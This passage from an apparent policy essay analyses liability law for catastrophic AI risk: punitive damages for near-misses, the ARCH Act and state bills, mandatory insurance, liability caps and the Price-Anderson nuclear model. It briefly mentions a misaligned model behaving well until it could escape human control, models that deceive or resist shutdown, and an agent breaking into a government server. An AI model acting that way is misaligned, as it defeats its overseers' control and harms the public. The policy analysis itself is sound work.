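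*Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007) is a greater obstacle. Gillman, Graber and Whittington's *Philip Morris USA v. Williams* excerpts the opinions. A smoker's widow won $821,000 in compensation and $79.5 million in punitive damages, a ratio of about 97 to 1, close to the one in the near-miss calculation. The Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that a jury may not punish a defendant for injuring people who are "strangers to the litigation". The defendant can't contest those people's claims, and the jury would have to guess how many there were and how badly they were hurt. JD Supra's *Punitive Damages and an Essential Jury* adds that a court may consider potential harm only to the plaintiff. In a lawsuit over a $50 million accident, almost everyone an AI catastrophe would have killed is a stranger to the litigation.

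A plaintiff could reply that the jury would be punishing the developer for creating a risk, and the Court did allow juries to treat a risk to the public as evidence of reprehensibility. The distinction is fine, and Stevens dissented partly because he saw little difference between increasing an award for that reason and punishing the defendant for harm to strangers. The Court didn't decide whether the $79.5 million was too much (Congressional Research Service, 2007), and the Oregon Supreme Court later upheld the award again. So a ratio of 97 to 1 can be upheld, but that case involved decades of deliberate deception.

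Lower courts have some discretion over the ratio of punitive to compensatory damages. Mayer Brown's *Eighth Circuit Okays 25:1 Ratio In Fraud Case* (2020) argues that the ratio isn't decisive, and that courts should also ask whether such wrongdoing usually goes undetected and whether compensation understates the plaintiff's harm. The California Supreme Court was stricter in *Simon v. San Paolo* (2005, reproduced by FindLaw). A buyer claimed to have lost a $400,000 profit on a property deal, but the court allowed only $50,000 in punitive damages on top of $5,000 in compensation.

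If a court does consider potential harm, the size of the award it would allow depends heavily on whether it discounts the catastrophe's harm for its low probability. An award of $4.9 billion is about 0.5% of $1 trillion, but about 33 times the total of $50 million in actual harm and $100 million in expected catastrophic harm. Based on that total, a one-to-one ratio would allow $150 million, and a nine-to-one ratio would allow $1.35 billion.

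| Limit on punitive damages | Largest award for a $50 million near-miss | Total expected yearly payment |
|---|---|---|
| No punitive damages | Nothing | $27 million |
| Equal to compensation | $50 million | $28 million |
| Nine times compensation | $450 million | $36 million |
| 25 times compensation | $1.25 billion | $52 million |
| Nine times actual plus expected catastrophic harm | $1.35 billion | $54 million |
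| Weil's formula without a limit | $4.9 billion | $125 million |

Some state laws already mention potential harm. Mississippi's statute, according to PocketLaw's *Section 11-1-65 Punitive Damages Limitations*, directs courts to compare the award with "the harm likely to result from the defendant's conduct" as well as with actual harm. A developer would argue that a catastrophe with a 0.01% chance isn't "likely". To avoid that argument, a drafter could write "the harm that the conduct risked, multiplied by its probability".

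Weil thinks a statute would also help by warning developers about such awards in advance, since fair notice is one of the Supreme Court's concerns. That seems right, but notice doesn't resolve the objections about ratios and strangers. Courts will probably reduce awards to well below what the formula requires.

### What the clause has to settle

Existing law generally requires malice or recklessness before a jury can award punitive damages. Weil would drop this requirement because punitive damages are needed when compensation alone deters too little, which can happen however careful the defendant was. In the AXRP interview, Weil admits that courts probably won't agree. The economists A. Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell argued decades ago that punitive damages should make up for the chance that a wrongdoer escapes liability, but courts didn't adopt their approach. Many judges and scholars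 think punitive damages should express disapproval, which makes it seem unfair to impose them on someone who did nothing wrong.

A state legislature can override the common-law requirement by providing, for example, that "a court shall award additional damages, without proof of malice or recklessness, if the measures best suited to preventing the injury would also have reduced the risk of a catastrophe for which the developer could not pay". This wording builds Weil's elasticity test into the statute. It also avoids the word "punitive", though courts would probably still apply the constitutional limits on punitive damages, because the additional damages exceed compensation and are meant to deter.

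The clause must also specify who estimates the catastrophic risk. Weil expects juries to do it after hearing experts for both sides. For each way the model might cause a catastrophe, one set of tests would estimate the probability that the model was capable of causing it, and another would estimate the probability that it would do so if capable. The sum of the expected harms is a minimum for N, because the experts will have missed some possibilities. Other evidence would include whether the model tends to seek power, deceive people or resist shutdown.

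Hindsight complicates these estimates. After a near-miss, people know that the model was dangerous, but also that the developer will probably withdraw it before it does anything worse. Weil would ask what a reasonable person with the developer's information would have estimated at the time of training or release. The accident could suggest which dangers to investigate, but the experts shouldn't raise their estimates just because it happened. Jurors may find this hard, so the statute should specify the date and information on which to base the estimates.

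A fixed formula would leave less to the jury. The economist Robin Hanson has proposed one that raises the damages for each item an accident meets on a checklist of ways AI could kill everyone. Weil finds it arbitrary because it gives every item the same weight and some items, such as a system's ability to improve itself, are matters of degree. Weil would accept a statutory formula if its inputs were easy to estimate, but doubts that anyone can write a good one yet. For now, it seems better to have the court appoint a neutral expert and require the jury to state its figure for each term, so that a judge can find and correct a mistake.

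The statute also needs to set a dollar value for deaths, because wrongful death law in almost every state ignores what life was worth to the person who died. As Weil points out, a court that applied this law literally would value a quick, painless human extinction at zero, because no relatives would survive to suffer a loss. The statute could instead use the figure American regulators use, roughly $10 million per life.

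Paying the whole award to the plaintiffs would give each clinical trial participant 200 times their loss. Weil therefore suggests sending part of it to a fund for AI safety. The plaintiffs' share must still be large enough to make the extra evidence worth gathering. The two sides might also settle and describe the whole payment as compensation, which would leave the fund with nothing. The statute could prevent this by giving the fund a share of any settlement that exceeds a set multiple of the plaintiff's documented losses.

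States disagree about whether insurance may cover punitive damages. The usual objection, that wrongdoers should pay for their own punishment, is weak here because the developer need not have done anything wrong and the damages are meant to make it pay for a risk. An insurer that might owe $4.9 billion would charge more to cover a dangerous model, so the developer would still have a reason to make the model safer. The statute should expressly permit this insurance, especially if it also requires developers to prove that they can pay.

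### Suppressed warnings, missing warnings and guesswork

Weil worries that developers might "iron out" the small accidents without reducing the catastrophic risk. The formula guards against this if courts apply it in full. If the example developer halved the frequency of near-misses but left the catastrophe just as likely, CT would fall and the award for each near-miss would double to $9.8 billion, so its expected punitive damages would remain $98 million a year. A nine-times limit would remove this protection. The protection also depends on the court knowing how common near-misses are, which the developer knows best and has a strong incentive to exaggerate.

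Near-miss damages raise a more serious problem with hiding accidents than with preventing them. The Australian agency whose server OpenAI's agent entered might never have found out if OpenAI hadn't emailed it. A developer that expected such an email to cost $4.9 billion would be tempted not to send it. Ramakrishnan's concern that liability discourages disclosure is therefore much stronger for near-miss damages than for ordinary compensation, and Weil's formula does not address it.

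One remedy is a larger award for concealed near-misses. Suppose one hidden near-miss in three would come to light anyway. If the statute tripled the award for concealment to $14.7 billion, the developer would expect to pay $4.9 billion whether it reported the near-miss or hid it. A slightly higher multiple, or a discount for reporting, would make reporting cheaper than concealment. Concealment is also reprehensible, so a large award for it would have a better chance of surviving constitutional review.

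Some catastrophes may come without a near-miss. A misaligned model might behave perfectly until it could escape human control. Other near-misses may not lead to a lawsuit. If a terrorist group used a model to develop a pathogen but was caught before releasing it, nobody would have an injury to sue over. Weil accepts that near-misses must be much more common than catastrophes for the rule to work. If there are 1,000 near-misses for every catastrophe, punitive damages can cover harms up to 1,000 times the largest insurable amount, but if there are only ten, they can cover harms up to ten times that amount.

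The example developer has 200 near-misses for every catastrophe and could pay $20 billion for each, so the rule could cover a harm of $4 trillion. If near-misses were rarer, the formula would soon require more than the company has:

| Yearly chance of a near-miss | Award required | Expected yearly punitive damages |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | $4.9 billion | $98 million |
| 0.5% | $19.6 billion | $98 million |
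| 0.1% | $98 billion | About $20 million |
| 0.01% | $980 billion | About $2 million |

Weil replies that the rule can influence developers as long as they expect near-misses, even if none happen. Weil also thinks near-misses are reasonably likely, because some dangerous systems will be short-sighted or will attempt something ambitious and fail. This is plausible for current agents, which have already broken into computers without hiding it very well, but it is less reassuring for more capable ones. If near-misses turn out to be rare, Weil would consider requiring government approval before release. A legislature could also charge developers in advance for extreme risks.

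The objection that juries can't estimate tiny probabilities seems the hardest to answer. Weil's example is a one-in-a-million chance of human extinction. At $10 million a life, the deaths of eight billion people would cost $80 quadrillion, and a millionth of that is $80 billion, four times the example developer's assets. If the chance were one in a billion, that figure would be $80 million. A thousandfold disagreement among experts about the probability could therefore decide whether the developer survives the lawsuit.

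Weil answers that juries can be wrong in individual cases as long as they aren't biased overall, because developers respond to the average award they expect. But this holds only if they can pay the awards. Suppose nine juries out of ten awarded nothing and the tenth awarded $49 billion. The average would be the correct $4.9 billion, but the developer could pay at most $20 billion, so it would expect to pay only about $2 billion for each near-miss.

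Weil also argues that regulators must estimate the same risks, at least implicitly, and do so earlier and with less information. This is a good reply to anyone who prefers detailed safety rules. But a jury has to put a number on the risk, while a regulator can require a sensible precaution without deciding whether the risk is one in a million or one in a billion.

### What the existing texts provide

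None of the bills or model acts appears to adopt the near-miss rule. Rhode Island's H 5224 resembles Weil's design in other ways but doesn't provide for punitive damages. Political caution may explain the omission. Weil told AXRP that legislatures almost never make it easier to sue, and that many of the state legislators Weil had spoken to feared opposition from technology companies. Weil hasn't abandoned the idea. A February 2026 talk at Harvard Law School presented punitive damages for uninsurable risks alongside strict liability and compulsory insurance.

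The Future of Life Institute's ARCH Act has no punitive damages clause either. It preserves other claims and remedies, so a victim could still seek punitive damages under a state's ordinary law by proving malice or recklessness. Its severity threshold would also exclude most near-misses, since by definition they cause much less harm than the catastrophe that could have occurred. A drafter adding Weil's rule would have to exempt near-misses from the threshold.

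The act does let the state attorney general seek civil penalties, which go to the government rather than to the victims. These are capped at $5 million "per violation", unless the harm is a significant disruption of critical infrastructure, in which case there is no cap. For the example developer's $2 billion accident, one $5 million penalty would add a quarter of a percent to what it owed, or $50,000 a year in expected payments. The act doesn't define a violation, so an accident that killed 100 people could bring penalties of up to $500 million if each death counted as one, or up to $5 million if the whole accident did.

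California's SB 1047 would have capped the penalty for a first violation at 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model. For a model that cost $139 million to train, the maximum would have been $13.9 million. A cap that rises with the size of the model is more sensible than a fixed amount, but this one is still far too small for a trillion-dollar risk.

A low maximum penalty could reduce punitive damages. Since *BMW v. Gore*, courts have compared punitive awards with the civil penalties for similar conduct. A developer facing a $4.9 billion award would point out that it is 980 times the ARCH Act's $5 million maximum. A state that wants large punitive damages shouldn't set a small penalty for the same event.

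Civil penalties may suit near-misses better than punitive damages do. The objection that most potential victims are not parties to the lawsuit is much weaker when the attorney general sues, because the attorney general represents the public. No plaintiff receives a windfall, and the state can act even when a dangerous incident has injured nobody. The penalty would still have to satisfy the Constitution's ban on excessive fines, which requires some proportion between the fine and the offence.

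The ARCH Act's exception for infrastructure comes closest to allowing this. If a model shut down a hospital network for a day and easily could have shut down the national grid, the attorney general could ask for a penalty based on the larger danger. But the act gives the judge no method for choosing between $5 million and $5 billion, and the developer would challenge any large figure as arbitrary. The statute should allow penalties for near-misses of every kind and direct the judge to base them on the expected harm for which no victim could collect damages, the chance that such an incident would become known, and whether the developer reported it.

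## Requiring insurance or proof of ability to pay

A near-miss award or a civil penalty does little to deter a developer that can't pay it. A legislature can address this by requiring developers to prove in advance that money will be available for victims. The proof could be an insurance policy, a bond from a financial firm that promises to pay if the developer doesn't, or assets the developer sets aside. Insurance might also make accidents less likely, because an insurer that has to pay for them has a reason to watch the developer.

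The ARCH Act, both Rhode Island bills and New York's A 8833 don't require developers to carry insurance or prove they can pay. The Future of Life Institute begins the ARCH Act's findings by claiming that no victim, deployer or downstream provider could "absorb or insure against" a catastrophe. That is a good reason to doubt that insurance could pay for a whole catastrophe, but it doesn't justify letting a company with $500 million train a dangerous model without any cover.

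Weil would make insurance compulsory. The Center for AI Policy's 2024 model act would have let a regulator decide whether to require insurance before granting a permit, and the regulator would have scored applicants partly on their plans for obtaining it, according to *A New Bill Offer Has Arrived*. The act required separate permits for training and deployment, so the regulator could have required insurance before a developer trained a model. But the act left the scoring criteria almost entirely to the regulator, so a developer couldn't have known how much insurance would be enough.

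### How much the money changes

This table adds insurance to the example developer and to the $500 million subsidiary from the discussion of thin companies. The insurance pays only when the company's own assets run out, and the last column includes what the insurer pays.

| Company | Insurance | Expected yearly payment |
|---|---|---|
| $500 million subsidiary | None | About $10 million |
| $500 million subsidiary | $500 million | $15 million |
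| $500 million subsidiary | $2 billion | $25 million |
| $500 million subsidiary | $5 billion | $26 million |
| Example developer, $20 billion | None | $27 million |
| Example developer, $20 billion | $20 billion | $29 million |
| Example developer, $20 billion | $30 billion | $30 million |

Requiring $1.5 billion of insurance would let the subsidiary pay all the damages for the $2 billion accident, rather than the quarter it could pay uninsured. Requiring more would add very little, because even $5 billion is only 0.5% of a trillion-dollar loss.

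For the full developer, $30 billion of insurance adds only $3 million a year, but it could still change a few decisions. The developer refused to spend $1.5 million a year to halve the trillion-dollar risk because this would have saved it only $1 million. With $20 billion of cover, the measure would save the developer and its insurer $2 million together, so it would be worth buying if the insurer passed on its saving through a lower premium. If the measure cost $3 million, it would still not be worth buying, although halving the risk is worth $50 million a year to everyone else.

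### What developers can buy

No insurer or group of insurers sells $30 billion of liability cover. Trout estimates that the largest liability policies in any industry are in the low billions, and that a company can get at most $20 billion by combining several. The market for catastrophic AI risks is far smaller. Based on conversations with insurers, Trout thinks a few of them might sell a few hundred million dollars of cover for 6% to 10% of the policy limit each year, but that cover would probably be unavailable much above $500 million. Ordinary cyber insurance typically costs 0.05% to 0.5% of the limit.

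At those prices, $500 million of coverage would cost the subsidiary $30 million to $50 million a year, although the insurer would expect to pay out only about $5 million. Most of the premium would compensate the insurer for uncertainty about the risk.

The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had obtained up to $300 million of insurance for new AI risks, though one person familiar with the policy said the real figure was much lower. Even $300 million would pay only 15% of the damages from a $2 billion accident.

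Developers also have general policies for professional errors, bodily injury and cyberattacks, few of which mention AI. When the wording is ambiguous, courts tend to side with the policyholder, so insurers have begun adding explicit exclusions. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, prepared generative AI exclusions that they could add to general liability policies from January 2026. Catastrophes were already mostly uninsured. Trout says existing policies almost certainly exclude war-like acts, nuclear and radiological harm, and the failure of critical infrastructure. The last of these is one of the four kinds of catastrophe in the ARCH Act.

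Some insurers, however, sell cover specifically for AI, including Chubb, Munich Re and start-ups such as Armilla AI, Testudo and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company. As of late 2025, these products covered only small and medium-sized accidents involving customers.

Some developers could pay for a disaster without insurance, but others probably couldn't. In mid-2025, Trout asked which of them could survive a sudden $20 billion liability. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon clearly could, because each had net assets in the hundreds of billions. Smaller firms such as Mistral and Cohere probably couldn't. OpenAI and Anthropic were hard to judge, because each would have had to raise the money from investors who had just watched it cause a disaster.

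According to one report that Trout cites, OpenAI also lost $5 billion in 2024 and, based on the company's own projections, could lose as much as $14 billion in 2026. A company losing money at that rate depends on its investors even without a disaster.

### Insurers as supervisors

An insurer can make a customer safer by charging less for a safer operation, making certain precautions a condition of cover, inspecting the premises, or refusing to insure. American Nuclear Insurers employs nuclear engineers, regularly inspects the plants it covers, and adjusts each plant's premium according to its inspection rating. Many cyber insurers won't cover a company that lets staff log in with only a password, and Trout suggests that an AI insurer could require protection against prompt injection. Refusal is a powerful threat under a mandate because a developer that nobody will insure can't legally operate.

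Suppose the subsidiary has $5 billion of cover and could halve the chance of the $2 billion accident for $6 million a year. The measure would save the subsidiary $2.5 million a year and the insurer $7.5 million. The subsidiary will adopt it if the insurer lowers the premium to match or requires the measure. If the insurer doesn't notice the difference, the subsidiary won't adopt the measure, because it would spend $6 million a year to save $2.5 million.

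Insurance can also make a developer less careful, a problem known as moral hazard. If the policy paid from the first dollar and the insurer didn't notice how careful the subsidiary was, the subsidiary would lose nothing in a $2 billion accident. It would then not spend even $2 million a year to halve the risk, though it would have done so without insurance. A research memo, *Negative Effects from Mandatory AI Liability Insurance*, predicts that this would lead to shallower evaluations, faster releases and a preference for precautions that are easy to display. A developer might also advertise its policy as proof that its models are safe.

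Weil would reduce moral hazard by having insurance start paying only when the developer's assets run out, as the table assumes. The developer then has as much to lose as it would without insurance. But victims might have to wait for a bankruptcy before the insurer paid anything. A statute could avoid this by making the insurer pay victims immediately and letting it recover the money from the developer, up to the value of the developer's assets.

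Strict liability makes insurers better supervisors. An insurer can reduce its payouts by preventing accidents or by making lawsuits harder to win, and under negligence the second may well be cheaper. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, report that the lawyers cyber insurers provide after a breach sometimes don't want anyone to record which safeguards were in place, in case a plaintiff finds out. Under strict liability, this information matters much less because the plaintiff doesn't have to prove carelessness. Trout adds that under negligence, a single insurer for the whole industry might prefer to keep safety standards low, because higher standards would make its customers easier to sue.

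### Trout's specialised insurer

In the December 2025 article, Trout tries to explain when insurance reduces harm despite moral hazard. Trout first asks what distorts a company's safety decisions, because an insurer can improve only decisions that are already bad, and then asks whether the insurer would make the effort to correct them.

Trout had expected inability to pay to be the main distortion, but concluded otherwise because $20 billion is not much money to most of the leading developers. Trout doesn't think Sam Altman or Elon Musk would behave very differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash for accidents. The more important distortions are the race for market share, the tendency of safety research to benefit competitors who didn't pay for it, overconfident founders, and the damage that one company's disaster would do to the reputation of all the others. An insurer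 doesn't compete with developers for market share, and if it covered the whole industry, it would benefit from safety research whichever developer used it.

These distortions are largest for rare catastrophes that harm third parties. Developers already have commercial reasons to fix the frequent errors that annoy customers. Trout therefore warns against a broad, shallow mandate that covers many companies for perhaps $100 million each. Insurers would compete for the business with little study of the risk and adjust their prices as claims came in. That approach is reasonable for wrong answers from chatbots, but not for pandemics.

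The better mandate would apply only to a few frontier developers, and only to specified catastrophes. It would require them to carry roughly $2 billion or more in cover from an insurer with a high financial strength rating. The policy could not exclude infrastructure failures or chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear harms.

It would also bar pure captives, which are insurance companies that a firm owns and that insure only that firm. Alphabet and Microsoft already have them. If captives met the requirement, the richest developers would insure themselves, and a captive would be unlikely to overrule its parent about a release. Smaller developers would then have to buy insurance in a market that had lost its biggest customers.

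Nobody sells $2 billion of this cover, so the mandate would force someone to create it. Trout would encourage developers to form a mutual, an insurer that its customers own. A mutual returns its surplus to its members and could borrow engineers from them, which would help because AI companies have nearly all the expertise. If the developers failed to agree, the state would set up a joint underwriting association, through which insurers share a risk that none of them wants to take alone. This would cost developers more, which should encourage them to agree.

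Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which sells AI insurance, although the company didn't fund the research. The argument about money is convincing, and the example developer's extra $3 million supports it. But it means the case for making the largest developers insure depends almost entirely on insurers supervising them well, which is much harder for a statute to require than a sum of money.

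An article on Lawfare proposes making the developers insure each other. If one of them couldn't pay for a catastrophe, the rest would jointly owe the remainder, as insurance companies in many states do when one of them fails. If five developers each had $20 billion, the victims of the trillion-dollar catastrophe could collect $100 billion, twice what they could collect from one developer with $30 billion of insurance. Each company would also have a reason to worry about its rivals' safety. But the scheme could bankrupt careful companies for a careless one's accident, and the nuclear industry's experience with a similar arrangement is discouraging.

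### Evidence from wells, fuel tanks and reactors

*Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower 2019) studies what happened when Texas tightened its rules and made oil and gas producers post bonds. The bonds were modest, at $25,000 to $250,000 depending on the number of wells. About 5% of producers left the market at once. These were mostly small producers, and they were more likely than others to have poor environmental records. Among those that stayed, the smallest 80% cut oil production by about 5% on average, while the largest 20%, which produced most of the oil, didn't change their output. Environmental damage, including groundwater contamination, fell sharply.

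This is close to the prediction in the table. Requiring proof of ability to pay changes the behaviour of companies that could otherwise avoid paying through bankruptcy, but has little effect on companies that would have paid anyway.

Yin, Pfaff and Kunreuther (2011), in *Can Environmental Insurance Succeed Where Other Strategies Fail?*, argue that insurance can work for underground fuel tanks where fines and safety rules fail. In their view, fines after a leak don't deter small owners who can go bankrupt, and regulators can't inspect enough sites to enforce the rules. The article is mainly about theory and the history of state programmes.

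The numbers come from a companion study, *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* (Yin, Kunreuther and White, 2011). Michigan used to pay for cleanups from a state fund that didn't charge more for riskier tanks. After the state ended this support, owners had to turn to private insurers, which did charge more for them. Using fourteen years of data on individual sites, the study found that the change reduced leaks by more than 20%, or over 3,000 fewer leaks in eight years. Owners had closed or replaced their worst tanks to get cheaper insurance.

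This is good evidence that insurers can make customers safer, but fuel tanks are an easy case. There are many thousands of them, they fail in familiar ways, and an insurer can learn a lot from a tank's age. Insurers of frontier developers would have none of these advantages. On the other hand, Trout's review of research on pollution insurance suggests that such insurance works better for catastrophic spills than for routine pollution, where it sometimes makes companies less careful.

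Nuclear power is the closest comparison, and its record is mixed. American Nuclear Insurers already covered plant operators when a reactor at Three Mile Island partly melted down in 1979. Since 1975, federal law had also required all operators to share the cost of a very large accident, but they would pay only after it happened. Neither arrangement had led operators to supervise each other effectively. After Three Mile Island, they set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants, and a mutual that insures only the institute's members and uses its inspections to set premiums.

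Trout takes this as evidence for mutuals and for premiums that companies pay in advance. That is plausible, but the operators had also just seen how badly one company's accident could damage all of them, and a federal regulator could close their plants. AI developers have seen no such accident and have no such regulator, so a mutual they formed only because a statute required it might be much less strict.

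### Can insurers price the risk?

Schwarcz and Wolff doubt that insurers can do this job for AI, because they have mostly failed to do it for cybersecurity. Most companies weren't required to report cyberattacks, so insurers lacked data. They assessed customers with long questionnaires that missed important technical details, and brokers and customers resisted anything more intrusive. Premiums therefore depended mostly on a company's revenue and industry, and a company that improved its security often paid no less. Insurers also didn't anticipate the surge in ransomware in 2019 and 2020, and then doubled or tripled many premiums.

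AI is hard to insure because there is little agreement about which safeguards work, models change faster than yearly policies are renewed, and a victim may never learn that an AI system was involved.

Trout replies that insurers can handle a risk they have noticed, even if they can't measure it well. They do badly with risks they haven't thought of, such as the September 11 attacks or the long business closures during the COVID-19 pandemic. By contrast, when the NotPetya cyberattack caused about $3 billion in insured losses in 2017, cyber insurers paid out only 32.4% of that year's premiums. This shows that they charged enough, but not that they made anyone safer, which is what Schwarcz and Wolff dispute.

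Trout's better reply is that crudely priced premiums still help. If premiums depend only on how many people use a model and in which industries, a developer gains nothing by being more careful, but it pays more for a wider release. Under negligence, a developer that takes reasonable care doesn't face this extra cost. The disadvantage is that careful developers subsidise careless ones. If one developer's expected claims are $5 million a year and another's are $25 million, and the insurer can't tell them apart, each might pay $15 million plus the insurer's costs. Reports of incidents and near-misses would help insurers distinguish between developers, so the statute should require developers to share them with their insurer.

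A second problem is that AI losses may all occur at once. Insurers normally rely on most customers not having an accident in the same year, but thousands of businesses may use the same model, so one fault could produce thousands of claims. Insurers also can't spread the risk much, because there are only a few frontier developers to insure. American property and liability insurers together have a surplus of about $1.1 trillion, and the trillion-dollar catastrophe would use up almost all of it. A mandate therefore can't require more coverage than insurers could pay out without failing, and only government cover could go much higher.

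The cost could also keep new companies out. If insurers charged 6% to 10% a year, $2 billion of cover would cost $120 million to $200 million, more than Cohere's annualised revenue in May 2025. Most of the companies that left Texas were ones the state had reason to want gone, but this requirement could also exclude a start-up that has a safe model and can't prove it. Trout suggests that the required amount could rise with a developer's activity. This would help start-ups, but a small company can train a model that does a great deal of damage.

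With a mutual insurer, the largest developers would own the company that decides whether a new rival may operate. The statute should therefore require the mutual to accept any developer that meets published safety conditions, and let a rejected developer appeal to the state insurance regulator.

### Writing the mandate

The statute should set the required amount and the acceptable forms of proof together, because the two serve different purposes. A bond, a captive insurer with its own money or a protected trust fund can compensate victims, but only someone outside the company who stands to lose money has a reason to inspect it. A workable compromise would require every covered developer to show that victims could collect at least $2 billion, but let it prove most of this with bonds or protected assets. The first $500 million would have to come from an outside insurer or a mutual, since that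 is roughly what the market might supply. The regulator could raise the insured share as more cover became available.

The clause should also define the required amount as what victims can collect for a single incident, after legal costs. Some policies deduct legal costs from the amount available to victims, and a long trial could use up a good part of it. Others have a high annual limit but a much lower limit per incident.

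The required insurance policy must cover the same events as the statute. Otherwise a developer could comply by buying a policy that excluded every catastrophe the statute was meant to address. A state that adopts near-miss damages should specify whether the policy must cover them. A state that adds an insurance mandate to the ARCH Act should make clear that the act's ban on indemnity clauses doesn't void the insurance.

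The statute should require coverage before a training run passes the compute threshold. A mandate that applied only at release would not cover a model that escaped during testing. The insurer would know little about an unfinished model, but it could inspect the developer's security and charge again before release, when it would know more. The regulator might reasonably accept less coverage for training than for release.

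The insurance also has to last as long as the model can cause harm. Many liability policies cover only claims made while the policy is in force. If a developer published a model's weights and let its policy lapse two years later, the policy would not cover someone the model injured in the third year. The statute should require coverage for any harm from a model that the developer trained or released during the policy period, even if the harm and the claim come later. Insurers dislike such long commitments, especially since asbestos claims arrived decades after they had sold the policies, so they may sell coverage only for a fixed period of perhaps five years after release.

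The state insurance regulator is the natural body to enforce these requirements. Developers would file proof of cover every year, and insurers would have to warn the regulator, say, 60 days before cancelling a policy. A developer that lost its cover would have to stop training and releasing covered models. It should have time to find replacement cover before it has to shut down a model that hospitals already rely on.

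Finally, the statute needs to provide for the possibility that no insurer will sell the required cover at any price. Otherwise, the mandate would become a ban on frontier AI that the legislature never voted for. Trout's joint underwriting association would work, but only if the statute creates it before the mandate takes effect.

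## Capping liability and compensating victims in tiers

An insurance requirement needs a limit because no insurer sells unlimited cover, but the developer's liability can still be unlimited. Weil's design, the ARCH Act and the Rhode Island and New York bills don't cap damages. Trout would cap damages and require enough money to cover the full cap to be in place in advance. The European Parliament proposed much lower caps in 2020. The operator of a high-risk AI system would owe at most €2 million per incident for deaths and injuries and €1 million for property damage and financial loss.

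### Trout's case for a cap

*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) proposes capping developers' liability for "Critical AI Occurrences", events that cause or easily could have caused catastrophic losses. A legislature could define these events by cost, type of technical failure, type of danger or the thing harmed, such as a power grid. Developers would be strictly liable up to the cap, and nobody else would be liable. Developers would lose most defences based on their own or the victim's conduct, but could still argue that the claimant wrongfully caused the event or failed to limit the damage.

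Trout points out that bankruptcy already caps liability, so victims would gain from an insurance-backed cap set well above what developers could pay. For the $500 million subsidiary, expected payments to victims could rise from about $10 million a year under unlimited liability with no insurance to $26 million a year under a $10 billion cap with $10 billion of guaranteed money. The entire increase comes from the guaranteed money, which a legislature can require without a cap.

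Trout also argues that premiums would be prohibitive without a cap. That would be true if developers had to insure their whole liability, but an insurer that sells a $500 million policy can lose only about $500 million, whether the developer owes $1 billion or $1 trillion. Some countries with nuclear power already require operators to guarantee less money than they could owe. According to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Nuclear Operators' Third Party Liability Amounts and Financial Security Limits* (2026), Germany and Switzerland impose unlimited liability on nuclear operators but require them to guarantee only €2.5 billion and €1.2 billion, respectively.

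Exclusive liability, which lets victims sue only the developer, probably does more than a cap to make the risk insurable. Suppose insurers will together risk $500 million on any one AI accident. Under exclusive liability, they can sell the developer a $500 million policy. If victims can also sue the cloud provider and every hospital that used the model, insurers must divide the $500 million among policies for all of these defendants, because one accident could trigger every policy.

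Trout's most debatable claim is that a cap much above, say, $200 billion would reduce the amount of AI development without making it more careful. Trout offers no evidence for that figure. If the example developer had $200 billion of guaranteed money behind it, halving the trillion-dollar risk would save the developer and its insurers $10 million a year. They would still refuse to halve it if the safety measure cost $15 million, even though society would gain $50 million a year. A higher cap could therefore make developers more careful. Less development isn't necessarily a drawback, since discouraging activities that do more harm than good is one of the main reasons for strict liability.

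Finally, Trout thinks AI's benefits to the rest of society justify keeping premiums affordable. This argument resembles Ramakrishnan's objection to strict liability. But a cap is a poorly targeted subsidy, because it is worth most to rich developers whose models could cause the worst catastrophes and nothing to developers whose models could never cause one.

### Who gains from a cap

A $10 billion cap lowers the example developer's expected payment only from $27 million to $26 million, because its $20 billion of assets already limit what it can pay. The cap lowers a richer company's expected payment much more. This table compares three companies that face the same yearly risks and have no insurance.

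| Cap | $500 million subsidiary | Example developer, $20 billion | Company with $400 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | About $10 million | $27 million | $65 million |
| $200 billion | About $10 million | $27 million | $45 million |
| $10 billion | About $10 million | $26 million | $26 million |
| $1 billion | About $10 million | $15 million | $15 million |

The $10 billion cap cuts the richest company's expected payment by 60% but doesn't change the subsidiary's. A legislature that wants a cap could set it at $10 billion or half the net assets of the developer and its affiliates, whichever is larger. The richest company's cap would then be $200 billion, and its expected payment would be $45 million.

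### How the Price-Anderson Act pays victims

Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957 to encourage private investment in nuclear power. The Act caps liability for reactor accidents and guarantees victims compensation in tiers.

The first tier is private insurance of $500 million for each nuclear site, the most that insurers will sell. A site with one reactor paid an average premium of about $1.1 million in 2025, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. That is 0.22% of the limit, while the insurers Trout spoke to would want 6% to 10% of the limit to cover catastrophic AI risks.

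If the damage exceeds $500 million, the operators of all large reactors share the excess equally, up to about $158 million per reactor. With 95 reactors in the pool, this second tier provides $15 billion. A 5% surcharge can bring the total for one accident to about $16.3 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025). The operators are not liable for damage above that total.

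Operators pay nothing into the pool until an accident happens. After that, they pay at most $24.7 million per reactor per year, so the pool would yield about $2.3 billion a year and take more than six years to pay out in full. To pay victims sooner, the U.S. Code's *Indemnification and limitation of liability* lets the regulator ask Congress for the money or, if Congress approves, borrow it from the Treasury. The operators then repay it with interest.

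*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), which recommends a similar structure for AI, describes the third tier as government money, which the statute doesn't guarantee. Once a court finds that the damage may exceed the cap, the president has 90 days to send Congress a compensation plan. Congress undertakes to do whatever it decides is necessary for "full and prompt compensation to the public", but the law doesn't specify an amount or a source of funds.

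Nobody knows how well the upper tiers would work, because no American accident has exhausted the first. Three Mile Island, the largest, cost the insurers about $71 million, including litigation. The Congressional Research Service cites media reports that the 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan caused more than $90 billion of damage to the public. It estimates that the cap for a similar American accident, involving three reactors at one site, would be $47.8 billion. Japan's government had to intervene financially even though Japan had no cap, so taxpayers will probably pay for a large enough disaster with or without one.

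European countries rely on taxpayers sooner than America does to compensate victims of nuclear accidents. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) describes three tiers under the Paris Convention system: at least €700 million from private insurance, €500 million from the country concerned, and €300 million from the member countries together. Governments provide more than half of that €1.5 billion, while in America the nuclear industry provides all of the first $16.3 billion.

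### What carries over to AI

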